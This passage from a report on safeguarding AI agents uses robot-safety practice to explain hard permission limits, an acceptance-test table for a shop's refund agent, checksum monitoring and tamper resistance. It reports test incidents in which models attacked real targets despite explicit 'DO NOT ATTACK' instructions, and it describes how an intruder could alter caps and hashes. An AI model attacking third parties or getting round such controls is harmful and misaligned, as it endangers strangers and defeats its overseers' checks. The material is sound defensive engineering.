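The practical answer is to apply the robot procedure to the simple layer that enforces the limits, such as the payment service's permissions or an external gate like Khan's. A missing permission works the same way for every model, both in tests and in real use. AISI (2026) similarly concluded from its own incident that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

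Järviniemi and colleagues added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary that Mythos 5 received, along with 16 pieces of evidence that the target was real. The model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. An operator would normally put such a rule in the prompt, where it might work better, but a firewall that blocked the target's address would have prevented an attack in all 25 runs.

A short program with fixed rules is also much easier to test. A tester can check the shop's €100 limit on each order by confirming that €100.00 passes and €100.01 does not. But fixed code can still contain systematic faults that simple tests miss. Suppose the agent has already refunded €950 today and sends two €50 refunds to different customers at the same time. If the program checks both against the €1,000 cap before it records either, it will pay both, bringing the total to €1,050. Tests that send one refund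 at a time would not reveal this fault.

The shop can use the letters from its risk assessment to decide how much checking each safeguard gets. For wrong refunds, rated b, the developer's own tests may be enough. Someone who did not write the code should review the protection against deleted records and confirm that staff can restore the backup.

Barez's objection to relying on a cage alone also applies to this layer, which can't determine whether a customer deserves a permitted refund. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about robots that run on large general-purpose AI models. A filter on the arm's motion can keep it from hitting someone, but it can't detect when handing over a knife is dangerous.

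They propose two gates. A decision gate checks whether a plan makes sense, and may use an AI model to do so, while an action gate enforces physical limits whatever the plan. In their example, a robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A crude rule against hot objects near children would freeze the robot while still holding the pan. With both gates, the robot slows down and takes another route, keeping 1 metre away instead of the 0.3 metres that would be enough to avoid a collision. They support the case for a second gate with illustrations rather than an experiment, so they don't show how well one would work.

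The shop could have a second model look for undeserved refunds. Suppose the agent approves 1% of fraudulent claims and the second model misses 10% of those. If their mistakes are unrelated, one fraudulent claim in 1,000 gets through. If the same e-mail fools both, as many as one in 100 could get through. Kim and colleagues warn that models from different companies may share training data and therefore weaknesses. The second model is worth having, but the shop should set its caps as if that model did not exist.

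### An acceptance test for the shop's agent

The shop's developer can test the limits before connecting any model. A script should run on the agent's machine, with the agent's credentials, and attempt each forbidden action directly. If the developer instead asked the agent to delete a record and it declined, the database's permissions would remain untested.

| Test | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Delete a record; open the folder of job applications | The database and the mail server refuse |
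| Refund €100.01; refund to a different card | The payment service refuses |
| Send two refunds at once, just below the daily cap | Only one goes through |
| Connect to an address that is not on the allow-list | The firewall blocks the connection |
| Change the agent runtime's settings | The sandbox prevents it |
| Shut down the gate | No effect goes through |
| Trigger the normal, protective and emergency stops | Each stops what it should, within the planned time |
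| Make an ordinary refund of €40 | The customer gets the money |

The last row matters because a system that refuses everything would pass most of the others. A refusal can also be misleading if the script misspells the record's name. The developer should therefore run the same deletion with an administrator's login on a copy of the database and check that it succeeds.

Developers need to time a software agent's stops, as they would a robot's. The shop's limit of 14 refunds a minute assumes that revoking the payment key takes 5 seconds. The shop's developer should time the revocation several times, including at a busy hour, and use the longest result. If revocation once took 65 seconds, the total delay would be 145 seconds instead of 85, and the limit would have to fall to 8 refunds a minute to keep the maximum loss at €1,000.

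Once the tests pass, the developer records the model version, prompt, tools, permissions, allow-list and caps, and computes a checksum of the record. A program can recompute the checksum every night from the live settings and raise an alarm if it differs. This detects a change but not a setting that was wrong from the start, so the tests have to come first.

Any change to the model, tools or permissions should trigger the tests again. Ferraro and colleagues quote a similar requirement for robot makers, whose instructions must describe the tests needed after someone changes a part, or adds hardware or software, that can affect a safety function. A new model doesn't alter the payment service's limits, so the script should give the same results within minutes. But a more capable model may find openings that the old one missed, so the developer should also let it attempt difficult tasks on a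 copy of the system. This trial can reveal weaknesses but can't prove that there are none. If the provider can update a model without changing its name, the shop should choose a fixed version, or it won't know when to repeat the tests.

Testing is itself dangerous. Swedish and Japanese studies found that many robot accidents happen outside normal operation. OSHA links this pattern to assembly, installation and testing, when workers first encounter the machine and its design errors become apparent. The cases from 2026 fit the pattern, since all four disclosures concerned agents under test. The comparison has limits, because companies searched their test records closely after the first disclosure and may know less about ordinary use. The people at risk also differ, since a robot under test endangers the engineers beside it, while these agents attacked strangers who didn't know a test was taking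 place.

To reduce this danger, the developer should first test the limits with the script alone, then connect the model to a copy with invented customers and no route to the internet or the payment service. The developer should add real credentials last, and an employee should approve each refund at first. AISI now also plans to check beforehand that an agent can complete its test task by the intended route, and to watch test runs live. The shop can do both with little effort. For example, it can check that its test e-mails contain valid order numbers.

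### Attackers and the safety settings

Failure rates describe only accidental failures. An attacker who can change a robot's speed limit can make the robot unsafe at any time, even if a relay would be expected to last 114 years. Each part of the 2025 standard therefore has two cybersecurity clauses, one in the design requirements and one in the requirements for the instruction handbook. Part 1 covers only security that affects the robot's safety, which excludes, for example, the theft of production data (ISO, 2025).

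Security also needs more upkeep than a steel fence. In the interview, KEBA's specialists say that many robots stay in service for a long time and that small manufacturers won't manage continuous security maintenance by themselves. KEBA has a commercial interest in saying this because it sells a platform for that maintenance, but agents need continuous maintenance too. A safeguard that passed its tests in March may be vulnerable in June because someone has published a flaw in the software it runs on, even though no setting or checksum has changed.

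The simplest checksums only detect accidental changes, because an attacker can choose new settings that give the same result. The shop should use a cryptographic hash, which makes such a match practically impossible to find, and keep the reference value on a system that neither the agent nor its runtime can write to. Otherwise an intruder could raise the refund cap and replace the recorded hash too. The nightly comparison should run on that separate system and send its alarm to the accountant as well as the developer, in case the intruder is using the developer's account.
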